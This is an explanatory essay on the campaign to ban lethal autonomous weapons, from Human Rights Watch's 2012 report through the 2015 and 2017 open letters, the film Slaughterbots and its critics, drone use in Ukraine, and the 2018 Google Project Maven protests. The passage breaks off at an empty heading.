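# Human Rights Watch and AI researchers on autonomous weapons

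## Human Rights Watch, AI researchers and the open letter of 2015

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch (HRW), an international organisation that investigates human rights abuses, called for a treaty to ban such weapons before any army fielded them. Over the next three years, much of the artificial intelligence (AI) profession came to support the idea, and in July 2015 researchers published an open letter calling for a ban. The two groups wanted nearly the same thing, but their reasons differed, sharply on some points, and critics within computer science found weaknesses in both groups' arguments.

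The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), of the University of California, Berkeley, explains autonomy in weapons by comparing it to a chess program. People write the program and somebody presses "start", but the program then picks the moves, soon in positions that no player has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise acts on what its camera records after launch, which the operator could not know beforehand. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person decides when to fire. Russell also excludes antimissile systems, which work autonomously but shoot at missiles, not people.

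Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a joint report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, classifies robotic weapons by the human role in their use. With a human "in the loop", the robot fires only on command. With a human "on the loop", it selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it does both without human involvement. HRW used the term "fully autonomous weapon" for all out-of-the-loop weapons, and also for those whose supervisor has so little chance to intervene that the supervision is a formality. The same worry lies behind "meaningful human control", the requirement that a person, not a machine, effectively decides on targets and the use of force. By 2015, nobody had settled how much time or information a person needs for control to be meaningful.

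### A ban on weapons that did not yet exist

HRW based its case in *Losing Humanity* on the protection of civilians. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to forgo any attack whose expected harm to civilians outweighs the military gain. HRW argued that robots would fail at both because the rules require judgement about other people's intentions. A soldier, for example, has to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter. HRW also argued that robots would lack the compassion that sometimes keeps soldiers from killing, and that a dictator who used them against his own people need not fear that they would change sides. Leaders might go to war more readily if they risked no troops. After an unlawful killing, it would be unclear who was responsible. HRW thought it hard, and arguably unfair, to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer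 liable for the robot's choice, and nobody can punish a robot. It also invoked the Martens Clause, a provision of the Geneva Conventions under which weapons are judged against the "dictates of public conscience".

HRW wrote that such weapons did not yet exist, but cited military and robotics experts who estimated that they could arrive within 20 to 30 years.

HRW had played a leading part in the campaigns behind the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, the 1997 treaty on antipersonnel landmines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. A new coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, copied the design of these campaigns. Seven non-governmental organisations founded it in New York on 19 October 2012, and it went public in London on 23 April 2013 with *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). Mary Wareham of HRW was its first coordinator. Article 36, a small British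 group on the steering committee, had called for a ban in March 2012, before HRW did.

Campaigners cited blinding lasers most often as a precedent because states had banned them before anyone used them on a battlefield. Steve Goose, the head of HRW's arms division, often pointed out that the United States had opposed the laser ban at first. Governments came to support it when they saw that their own forces would be safer if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did. The comparison is limited, because an army loses little by giving up one kind of laser, whereas autonomy might improve almost any weapon it owns.

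The laser ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose roughly 120 member states meet at the United Nations in Geneva. The Campaign took its new cause to the same forum. In November 2013 the members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and they held meetings of experts in May 2014 and April 2015. Neither meeting had a mandate to negotiate. Each November the members decided whether to continue the talks. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

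### The researchers who were there first

Some roboticists needed no persuading by HRW. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of roboticists, ethicists, lawyers and others, had existed since 2009 and helped found the Campaign. HRW had interviewed ICRAC's chair, Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, by telephone for *Losing Humanity*, and credits him for its working definition of a robot.

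ICRAC collected signatures from computer scientists, engineers and roboticists for a short text that Sauer posted on its website in *The Scientists’ Call* (2012). Sharkey announced in *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* (2013) that 272 people from 37 countries had signed it by October 2013. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and James Hendler, a former chief scientist of an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

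The signatories' reasoning was close to HRW's. They saw no clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately or judge proportionate force, or would be able to in the foreseeable future. They also feared that such weapons would undermine human responsibility. They added a concern from their own field, that the algorithms of opposing sides might interact unpredictably and start or escalate a conflict. The researchers who spoke up in 2013 did so mostly as sceptics about the technology.

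### HRW approaches the wider field

Russell, a member of HRW's Northern California committee, became involved in February 2013, when the organisation emailed him to ask for his support for its new campaign. The email raised the possibility that robots would shoot children playing with toy guns. Russell recalls being confused, and replying that computer scientists might start with a professional code of conduct against designing algorithms that can decide to kill humans. HRW had already recommended a milder code for roboticists in *Losing Humanity*, meant to make developers consider the legal and ethical concerns at every stage. In a 2023 interview with Zeta Alpha, Russell described his reply more bluntly. He said he had told HRW that he did not really agree with its arguments, but that everyone should work for a ban anyway because the weapons would end up as weapons of mass destruction.

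The first company to back a ban was Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles with 56 employees. In an August 2014 statement, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reprinted in *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014), Clearpath ruled out systems in which no human makes the final decision on a potentially lethal action. It kept its military customers, including the US and Canadian defence departments, and promised them more autonomous systems for jobs such as logistics and reconnaissance.

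A reporter for The New Atlantis (2015) later questioned Ryan Gariepy, the co-founder who drafted the statement, about that line. Gariepy said he would not write navigation software for an autonomous tank even if somebody else handled the guns, because that was already a lethal autonomous weapon. Asked about a drone with a taser, or an algorithm that steers a missile away from people, he gave up trying to answer. He said he had a business to run and wanted a law so that he would not have to think about such cases. He also admitted that the pledge had helped him recruit good engineers, which makes the sacrifice look smaller than the company's statement implied.

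Goose took the request to the profession as a whole in January 2015, at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas. In *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*, Goose (2015) asked members to consider signing ICRAC's statement and asked AAAI to declare its opposition to fully autonomous weapons. He reminded them that AAAI's charter commits it to the "responsible use" of AI. He also wanted their expertise for drafting a treaty, and said that definitions come last in such negotiations.

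He specified that a ban would not affect AI research in general, military robotics, full autonomy in civilian life, or even a good deal of autonomy in weapons. It would stop research and development only on technology that has no use except in fully autonomous weapons, or that its developers explicitly intend for them. Taken literally, the "no other use" test covers almost nothing, because tracking, navigation and planning software all have civilian uses. The ban would then depend on developers' intentions, which an outsider can rarely prove. This wording was good for persuading researchers, but an inspector would find it hard to apply.

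AAAI was slow to answer. In April 2015 Russell told diplomats that several professional associations were moving towards votes on the matter. In February 2023 he was still predicting that the associations would hold serious discussions "fairly soon".

Russell spoke at the CCW's April 2015 meeting, where the organisers had asked him to explain autonomy, say whether autonomous weapons were feasible, and weigh their pros and cons. He disagreed with HRW about feasibility. The campaigners were repeating an estimate of 20 to 30 years, but his robotics colleagues thought the weapons would take "18 months, tops", and every component already existed in some drone, self-driving car or video-game program. He thought a weapon was even easier to build than a self-driving car, because the car must make no mistakes, while a weapon that works 80% of the time meets military standards.

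In his speech to the diplomats, Russell set morality aside and appealed to national self-interest. He argued that without a human operator, a lethal machine can shrink to a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them. Since none needs a pilot, one person could launch them all, and small states or armed groups could afford to do so. Russell turned this scenario into a film two years later. By his own account, the speech made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British. The diplomats were more comfortable with the language of Human Rights Watch (2015), which counted nearly two-thirds of the opening government statements as citing the need for meaningful human control.

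### The letter

Researchers released the open letter on 28 July 2015, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute (FLI, 2015), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, put the four-paragraph text online.

The letter begins by defining autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Its example is an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet preset criteria and kills them. The definition excludes cruise missiles and drones whose pilots make all the targeting decisions. The signatories state that such weapons are feasible, "practically if not legally", within "years, not decades".

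The 2015 open letter says that robots might spare soldiers' lives and might also make war easier to start, but it does not decide between the two points. Its main concern is whether an arms race begins at all. It argues that if one major power pushes ahead, others will follow. Because the weapons, unlike nuclear arms, need no rare materials, every significant military will mass-produce them and they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The letter predicts that they will then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories judged them ideal for assassination, for subduing populations and for killing members of one ethnic group.

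The third paragraph compares AI researchers to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no wish to build chemical or biological weapons and who supported the treaties against them. The signatories wrote that AI researchers feel the same and do not want others to "tarnish their field" and provoke a backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of AI. In the last sentence, they called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

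The letter called for a ban on "offensive" autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" but defined neither term. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who helped announce it, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the imprecision left room for bargaining at the end of any negotiation. Russell, one of its main authors, told the same magazine that signing committed people only to the call for a ban. In theory, a person could consistently argue for a worldwide ban while building AI weapons, say to counter an enemy's unprovoked AI attack. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed along with 21 of his staff, so the difference between supporting a ban and refusing to build weapons became somewhat more relevant when Google took on Pentagon work in 2017.

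On the day the letter was released, NPR (2015) reported that more than 1,000 scientists and researchers had signed it, while other early reports put the figure at 1,500. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people on 29 July. A later update to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) gave 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others by 15 January 2016. Signing never closed, and Russell's figures for 2022 are 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others.

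The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *2015* (2015), the coalition's review of the year, says that its own outreach "helped pave the way" for the letter. It names Goose's speech in Austin, a talk with AI experts at Davos by HRW's director Ken Roth, and a presentation by ICRAC's Heather Roff at a conference in Puerto Rico. The people closest to the letter do not mention any of these events. NPR reported that the letter was Russell's idea. Russell traces it to an article he had published in *Nature* and to a feeling after Geneva that the treaty's supporters in AI needed more than slides. Max Tegmark, a founder of FLI, wrote only that the institute had "helped organize" the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) lists the institute's share as hosting the letter and checking signatures.

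The Campaign's claim still has some merit. FLI held the Puerto Rico conference, so Roff was addressing the right people, and she later signed the letter. But the best-documented link is HRW's 2013 email, which the Campaign left off its list. Without that email, Russell might never have taken up the subject.

The letter changed little in Geneva at first. In November 2015 the CCW's members agreed to hold a third week of talks the following April, this time to agree by consensus on recommendations for further work. The Campaign counted nine states and observers that had called for a pre-emptive ban by the end of that year. They included Pakistan, Cuba and the Holy See, but none of the leading developers of military robots.

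### Two cases for one ban

HRW's case overlaps with the letter's. The Campaign had warned of a robotic arms race at its launch, and Goose told AAAI that autocrats and armed groups might get hold of the weapons. But HRW's case rested mainly on dignity, the laws of war, accountability and doubt about machine judgement. The letter barely mentions these and focuses on cheap, effective weapons and the reputation of AI.

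The warnings from HRW and the letter's signatories are in tension over what machines can do. HRW warned that robots would kill the wrong people, while the signatories feared they would kill their intended targets. A weapon that mistakes a child with a toy gun for a fighter does not seem ideal for assassination. Russell told Zeta Alpha that AI researchers would find the doubt about distinguishing civilians "sort of an insult", and he bet that the field could solve the problem. By 2022 he was calling the focus on accidental targeting a "strategic mistake". His criticism has merit, because an argument from poor accuracy weakens as accuracy improves, and a government can present each improvement as a reason to deploy.

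The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because finding everyone who fits a description is a different task from judging whether a particular person is a lawful target or whether the likely deaths of bystanders are excessive. A warlord needs a machine to do only the first and can tolerate errors. A machine may therefore be good enough to commit murder but not to comply with the law, so HRW and the researchers could both have been right about the technology of 2015. HRW also made an objection from dignity, which applies even to a flawless machine. Russell did not dispute this objection but doubted that it would persuade governments that distrust one another's morals.

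The letter's word "offensive" is harder to reconcile with HRW's position. Walsh wrote in The Conversation on the day of release that armed forces could still use any defensive technology they liked, while HRW wanted a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. If the wrong lies in letting a machine decide who dies, a gun that automatically shoots people at a border is as bad as a drone that hunts them. Russell gave NPR a frightening example that was clearly defensive, the sentry robots in Korea's Demilitarized Zone, which can track a person at two miles and have an automatic mode.

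The signatories also disagreed about whom to fear. Mark Gubrud, who taught peace and defence studies at the University of North Carolina, dismissed the threat from small actors and saw the danger in stockpiles held by the great powers. A treaty suits that danger better than it suits the letter's terrorists and warlords, who sign no treaties. Walsh answered that a ban would at least force such groups to build the weapons themselves, because they would have no manufacturer to buy from. A week after the letter's release, Scientific American published *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015), an essay from inside the Campaign that simply set HRW's reasons beside the letter's.

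### Goose against Arkin

Later in 2015 *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main US computing society, printed a debate between Goose and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who had written a book on governing lethal behaviour in autonomous systems. Arkin based his case against HRW on the protection of civilians, HRW's own central concern.

In Communications of the ACM's *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, Ronald Arkin argues that robots should be compared with human soldiers as they actually behave, not with an ideal. Soldiers have slaughtered civilians for millennia, and modern war puts them under stress that nobody can bear well. He argues that a robot can hold fire when unsure, because it need not shoot first to save itself, and that it feels no anger. It can also combine more information, faster, than a person can, and avoid "scenario fulfillment", the habit of seeing what one expects,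 which contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988. Arkin also uses HRW's own position against it. HRW treats the use of precision-guided munitions in cities as a moral imperative, and he suggests that an autonomous weapon might be a mobile precision munition that can decide not to fire.

Arkin proposed using autonomous weapons only for narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, in wars between states where few civilians are present. The weapons would operate alongside soldiers, and a human could override them. He supported a moratorium until research had shown whether the humanitarian benefit was real, but he argued that a ban would end that research too early.

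In an essay that Human Rights Watch also published, Goose conceded that nobody can prove a technical fix impossible. But he wrote that nobody can prove one possible either, so under the precautionary principle the burden of proof falls on those who want the weapon. He also rejected the argument that the weapons could be limited to narrow missions. Once they are in the arsenal, he argued, commanders in the heat of battle will be tempted to use them elsewhere, and once they are legitimate, manufacturers will mass-produce them. He added that a ban attaches a stigma that restrains even states outside the treaty. Some supporters of the weapons argued that machines would not act out of anger or fear, but Human Rights Watch had replied in 2012 that emotions also hold soldiers back.

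In the short term, a moratorium and a ban would have had much the same effect, since both keep the weapons off the battlefield. The two sides disagree over who bears the burden of proof and whether a limited permission would stay limited. On the second question Goose seems to have the stronger argument, because Arkin's benefits depend on conditions that no robot can enforce on the general who deploys it. Russell similarly argues that the claim that autonomy saves civilians holds only if armies use the new weapons as they use drones. If they use them more often, or in less clear-cut settings, deaths could rise even as accuracy improves. But Goose had no good reply to the possibility that in some narrow setting the machine would kill fewer innocent people, which leaves only the objection from dignity. Walsh drew a third conclusion from the *Vincennes*, that AI should identify the target and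 a person should decide whether to fire.

Vardi, the magazine's editor, believed neither side. In *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he expected military designers to keep aiming mainly for lethality, with protecting civilians a minor goal at best. He objected to Goose that a lethal action in modern war already results from many decisions, some made by people and some by machines, so the line that autonomous weapons would cross is vague. The same objection applies to the letter, because its request depends on the phrase "meaningful human control", and Walsh had been content to leave such definitions to the diplomats.

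## The company founders' letter and the film Slaughterbots, 2017

In December 2016 the CCW's members replaced their informal talks on autonomous weapons with a more formal Group of Governmental Experts, chaired by the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. Its first session was due to open on 21 August 2017 but was cancelled because some states had not paid their dues. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, writes that Brazil owed by far the most and had paid nothing since 2010. Toby Walsh and his fellow organisers still released an open letter to the group on 21 August, at a large AI conference.

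Walsh wanted to show that industry shared the worries of the researchers behind the 2015 letter, so the signatories of the 2017 letter were founders of robotics and AI companies. IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* counted 116 of them from 26 countries. *Open Letter to UN*, from Walsh's university, UNSW, gives a later total of 137 from 28 countries. Press coverage led with Elon Musk's signature. Other signatories included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and founders of robot makers in China and Russia.

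The letter was written on behalf of "companies", but founders signed it, and nobody signed for Google, which owned DeepMind. UNSW therefore slightly overstated its backing by presenting it as the first joint stance by AI and robotics companies.

The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) warns of a "third revolution in warfare" and of weapons that despots, terrorists or hackers could turn on innocent people. Its request is mild. It asks governments to work hard at preventing an arms race and protecting civilians, and ends by imploring them to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", but it does not use the word "ban". The founders also promised nothing about their own products. Some companies did so only with the pledge of July 2018.

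Even so, most readers heard that the letter called for a ban. Conn (2017) titled FLI's announcement *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*. Morris (2017) noted that the letter was "more circumspect" than the accompanying press release, but *Fortune*'s headline for the article was *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*. Walsh, the organiser, told IEEE Spectrum that an international ban was probably the best solution. The press release therefore matched his view, but it is unknown whether all 116 founders shared it.

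Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, the first to sign, had doubts about enforcement. He told IEEE Spectrum that he had found no technical feature that both makes a weapon fully autonomous and is easy for an outsider to audit. He preferred fail-safes that record which person authorised an attack. In Geneva that November, two expert speakers said that inspectors could verify a ban much as they verify the Chemical Weapons Convention, with help from industry. This does not really answer Gariepy, because chemical inspectors can count tonnes of a precursor, while the difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software update.

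### Who made Slaughterbots

Russell had meanwhile decided that the researchers were failing to explain the danger. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he described a meeting at which a very senior US defence official assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the runaway AI of the *Terminator* films. Russell was still worried, as he had told diplomats in 2015, that one person could launch any number of weapons, and he thought a short film would make this clear.

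Russell wrote a one-page treatment and then met people who could produce it. By his account, little of it survived, and the production company thought of opening with a sales presentation. FLI agreed to pay once there was a rough script. In an impact study submitted to REF, the British assessment of university research, the University of Hertfordshire says that FLI commissioned the film and gives a figure of about £250,000. Stewart Sugg directed it for the production company Space Digital, and the film's page on shortfil.ms credits Matt Wood and Russell as writers. The crew shot at the university, in Peterborough and in Edinburgh. Every drone in the film is computer-generated.

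The Future of Life Institute (FLI) produced *Slaughterbots*, not the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The Campaign hosted the event where Russell showed the film to diplomats on 13 November 2017, during the expert group's postponed first session. Cobb (2017) was already confusing the two roles three days later, telling blog readers in *The serious stuff* that the Campaign had made the video. FLI probably contributed to the confusion by attributing the release to "a coalition of AI researchers and advocacy organizations" in its own announcement, reproduced by Kumar (2017) in *FLI November, 2017 Newsletter*. The Campaign's own report, by Wareham, names FLI as the producer.

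### From the sales pitch to the attacks

The film lasts under eight minutes. In it, the head of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, goes on stage to show an audience a drone that fits in his palm. The drone recognises faces, dodges attempts to catch it and carries a small shaped charge, an explosive built to direct its force one way. It flies at a mannequin and blows a hole in the skull. He then says swarms of these drones make nuclear weapons obsolete, because a $25 million order can kill half a city and nobody can stop them.

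The film then shows news reports that drones have killed US senators and that nobody knows who sent them. Drones next attack students who had campaigned for human rights. In both attacks, the drones target particular people and leave others alone.

Russell appears for the last forty seconds. He says that the film shows the results of "integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have" (as transcribed by Common Dreams) and that little time is left to act.

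The film does not set out its argument formally, but it amounts to this:

1. The components of such a weapon already exist.
2. Engineers can combine them cheaply.
3. One person can launch very many, because none needs a pilot.
4. Defences against them fail.
5. So only a treaty can prevent mass killing.

Russell told Crowder that a good team could, within a few months, build a single quadcopter that enters a building, finds a person by face and hands over a rose. He said a wartime crash programme would take less than two years to produce a miniaturised, mass-produced weapon. He now thought that even 50% reliability would be enough. He told Breaking Defense (2019) that an M1A2 tank costs about $9 million and that there are "far cheaper ways to flatten a city".

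He was more careful about defences than the film's salesman, who calls the drones unstoppable. When asked whether they really were, he said a salesman could be expected to say so, but that he himself knew of no effective countermeasure. A US Navy laser could bring down one fairly large drone at a time.

He also conceded that anyone who builds only a few dozen drones may as well have people fly them, because human pilots are better. The film leaves this out. Autonomy becomes necessary only for someone who wants to launch tens of thousands. A treaty would therefore work as the chemical weapons treaty does, by keeping large quantities off the market, even though almost anybody can look up a recipe.

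### Scharre's objections and FLI's reply

The best-known critic was Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In his IEEE Spectrum article *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film worked well as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban.

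Scharre did not dispute that the components exist, and he thought the technology for crude autonomous weapons was already too widespread to keep from terrorists. He judged four assumptions, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful": that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks.

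Two of Scharre's four points concern the step from one drone to a massacre. A hobbyist may build one killer drone, but a hundred thousand reliable ones require a factory, and Scharre saw no reason why a government would order them for killing civilians or let them fall into the wrong hands. He also pointed out that the US government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down, hack and net small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Against larger drones that first blow holes in the walls, as they do in the film, he recommended several layers of defence.

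He also disputed the conclusion, arguing that a ban would not stop terrorists from building crude weapons at home and might not cover the drones in the film, which are "fairly discriminate". The second objection has some merit, since a person who loads a senator's photograph into a drone has arguably already selected the target, and the drone only has to find him. But an order to kill everyone who shared a certain video leaves the choice of victims to software, and most definitions of an autonomous weapon would cover that.

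Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018, together with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of FLI. They went through Scharre's points one by one and maintained that autonomous weapons could plausibly become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They wrote that the historical record contradicts the claim that a ban would be useless or harmful, and called it "wishful thinking" to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

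In much of this exchange, Russell and Scharre were talking about different weapon makers. Russell wanted a treaty to stop factories from mass-producing the weapons, while Scharre objected that it would not stop people from building them in garages. Both can be right, in which case the question is whether people working in garages could build enough to carry out a massacre. Russell's remark about human pilots suggests that he did not expect them to. The real disagreement was over whether states would build such weapons in bulk and lose control of some, which engineering arguments cannot settle.

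In his final contribution, which CNAS (2018) excerpted, Scharre observed that people who agree on what is feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because politics and institutions matter as much as engineering. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) cited a recent attack with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria. He predicted that armed groups would carry out more and larger attacks of this kind, with more autonomy and eventually with swarming, but not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction".

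### The audience and the diplomats

By 22 December 2017 the film had more than two million views. Prolific North's *Space Film & VFX releases sequel to viral film Slaughterbots* later put the total at over 70 million, which presumably includes copies on many platforms. Wareham says the film played a central part in the press coverage of the Geneva meetings.

The diplomats agreed on little beyond having the expert group meet for ten days in 2018, again by consensus and without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Campaign had asked for at least four weeks and called 2017 a "lost year". Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed even a political declaration. But Russell counted the continuation as a small victory, since Russia might have blocked it. He put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even.

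Brazil, Iraq and Uganda also came out for a ban that week, bringing the total to 22 states. The timing suggests that the film did not prompt Brazil or Iraq, which announced their positions in the opening debate on the Monday it was shown, since governments usually prepare such statements in advance. Uganda spoke later in the week, but nothing on record connects its decision with the film. Even Wareham, who had good reason to publicize any effect on governments, claims only that the film affected the media.

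FLI released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, in late 2021, from the same production company. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, describes a future in which militaries and other groups prefer such weapons. By then, the request had narrowed to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Russell had mentioned that option to Crowder in 2017 because he thought autonomy in submarine warfare or aerial combat was less likely to produce a weapon of mass destruction.

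### What recent wars show

The film was roughly right about cost. Its $25 million price for killing half the people in a city of a million works out at $50 per victim, if no drone misses. The small attack drones common in Ukraine cost several hundred dollars each. At $500 each, half a million of them would cost $250 million, which is ten times the film's price but no more than the price of 28 of Russell's tanks. *Moving Targets*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes how such drones have given armed groups as well as states a cheap air force, and predicts that violent extremists will adopt them.

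Scharre was closer to the truth about defences than the salesman, though by less than he expected. Both armies in Ukraine jam drones and hang nets, a larger version of chicken wire, over supply roads. Jamming is effective enough that many drones now trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio. Drones can also hunt drones: Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) describes a 2021 trial in Utah in which the DroneHunter, an interceptor, pursued an intruder that radar had detected. But a university campus lacks the defences that soldiers have at the front. Russell objected that interceptors would have to be waiting wherever somebody might attack, and the security researcher Nicholas Weaver made a similar point about cities, where police cannot carry secret military equipment in the back of a car.

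Autonomy has come more slowly than the film implied. Choussat (2026) reports that people still fly most small war drones, by radio or cable, and that AI takes over only for the final leg of the attack. This use of AI is well documented, and jamming encourages it, because a drone that steers itself at the end no longer needs the radio signal. Scharre made a comparison with cars for 80,000 Hours, saying that everyone can picture one without a steering wheel, but that in practice the automation arrives in increments.

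Reports of full autonomy in combat are much weaker. In the best-known, a UN panel of experts wrote in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been capable of attacking without a data link to their operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had chosen and killed a person by itself. By 2022, Russell nevertheless held that autonomous weapons existed and were in use. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, a 2025 scholarly volume, calls weapons beyond human control largely a "conceptual possibility". The two statements are compatible, since a drone can select its own target without being beyond human control, but neither supports the claim that machines already wage war alone.

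Large drone attacks have so far needed large crews. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at several air bases, much like the shipping container attack Russell described. Russell feared an attack by a single operator, but President Volodymyr Zelensky said this one involved 117 drones and as many operators.

Choussat says human pilots are used because battlefields are full of camouflage, decoys, counterdrone defences and friendly troops, which software still handles badly. The students in the film have none of these. A machine that cannot yet tell a disguised tank from a decoy might still find an undisguised face, so the slow progress of autonomy at the front is weak evidence that civilians are safe from autonomous weapons.

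## Project Maven and the pledges of 2018

In autumn 2017, soon after the founders' letter, Google began work on a Pentagon contract that thousands of its employees later opposed.

The Pentagon had set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron reported in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that the programme's first task was to use software to detect and identify up to 38 kinds of object in the footage. The software could also track individuals as they came and went from different places. By December 2017 the military was reportedly using it against the Islamic State.

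Google described its part as small. It said it supplied interfaces to TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data. TensorFlow is open-source, which suggested that the Pentagon was getting little it could not have had anyway. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) shows closer involvement. In October 2017 a Google team visited an Air Force base to meet the analysts who would use the product, and its engineers kept working with the military to adapt it. The contract ran through another company, ECS Federal, and its terms kept Google's name out of press releases unless both sides agreed. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told employees that the deal was worth "only" $9 million. An internal email put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and projected that the programme would grow to $250 million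 a year. Quartz reported that Google managers had also pitched a tool for watching vehicles and crowds across an entire city.

### Objects and targets

Maven was not an autonomous weapon. The software might label a truck in an image, an analyst would look at the image, and other people would decide whether to attack. Google relied on this point, saying that the technology "flags images for human review" and was for "non-offensive uses only". In April 2018 it added that the work was meant to save lives and spare people tedious labour.

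Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, warned Google that identifying objects "could quickly blur" into identifying targets. *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, an open letter from ICRAC signed by academics, explains how this might happen. Commanders who find the software reliable will be tempted to cut back human review. The Pentagon already planned to install image analysis on drones, including armed ones, and from there it is a short step to letting the drones fire on their own. The prediction about commanders fits HRW's 2012 warning that supervision can shrink to a formality while a human officially remains in charge.

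Calling the software "non-offensive" was a weak defence, because the word described how it processed images and left out what the military used them for, which in a drone campaign includes finding people to strike. The claim about saving lives was more plausible, because an analyst with better tools may make fewer mistakes. But more accurate image recognition does not correct the criteria for choosing targets. ICRAC pointed out that some US strikes targeted people for their patterns of behaviour, as seen from the air, and that analysts had treated adult men in general as militants.

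### The letters to Google

The protest began inside the company, where word of Maven spread on a mailing list in late February 2018. Gizmodo first reported the story in early March.

Wareham wrote to Google's leaders on 13 March, quoting earlier statements from within the company (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had said in January that "countries need to demilitarize AI". DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had told a UK parliamentary committee in 2016 that it supported "a ban by international treaty" on weapons that find targets and use lethal force without meaningful human control. DeepMind had made that statement as a company, whereas only individual employees had signed the 2015 letter. Wareham asked Google to explain its part in Maven, publicly support a treaty and adopt a policy against work aimed at fully autonomous weapons, but she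 did not ask it to leave Maven.

The employees' letter to Pichai became public on 4 April, and Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* prints it in full. They wanted Google to cancel the project and to promise that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". That promise would rule out remotely piloted drones, which the Campaign's ban would allow. But the employees did not mention a treaty. Greene had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons, and they answered that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with both. They also argued that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent.

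More than 3,100 employees had signed by early April and nearly 4,000 by mid-May, when Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen were resigning. Some of those who left objected to any military work. Others complained that executives had become secretive and stopped listening.

ICRAC released the academics' letter on 14 May. Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani wrote it, combining the employees' demands with the Campaign's. They asked Google to end the Maven contract, develop no military technology and keep its users' personal data out of military operations, and also to renounce autonomous weapons and support a ban. Just over 90 academics had signed on the day of release, more than 800 later that month and 1,179 by 25 June.

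On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*. The existing contract ran until March 2019. On 7 June Google published its AI Principles, which included a promise about weapons. Google staff sent the principles to Wareham and thanked her for her input, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Google, other companies must endorse ban*.

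Google workers then made their case to diplomats. Amr Gaber, a software engineer speaking for himself, addressed a Campaign briefing for CCW delegates in August 2018, and a tech worker from Dublin spoke at another in November. Gaber talked about policing and domestic surveillance as well as war.

### Who moved Google

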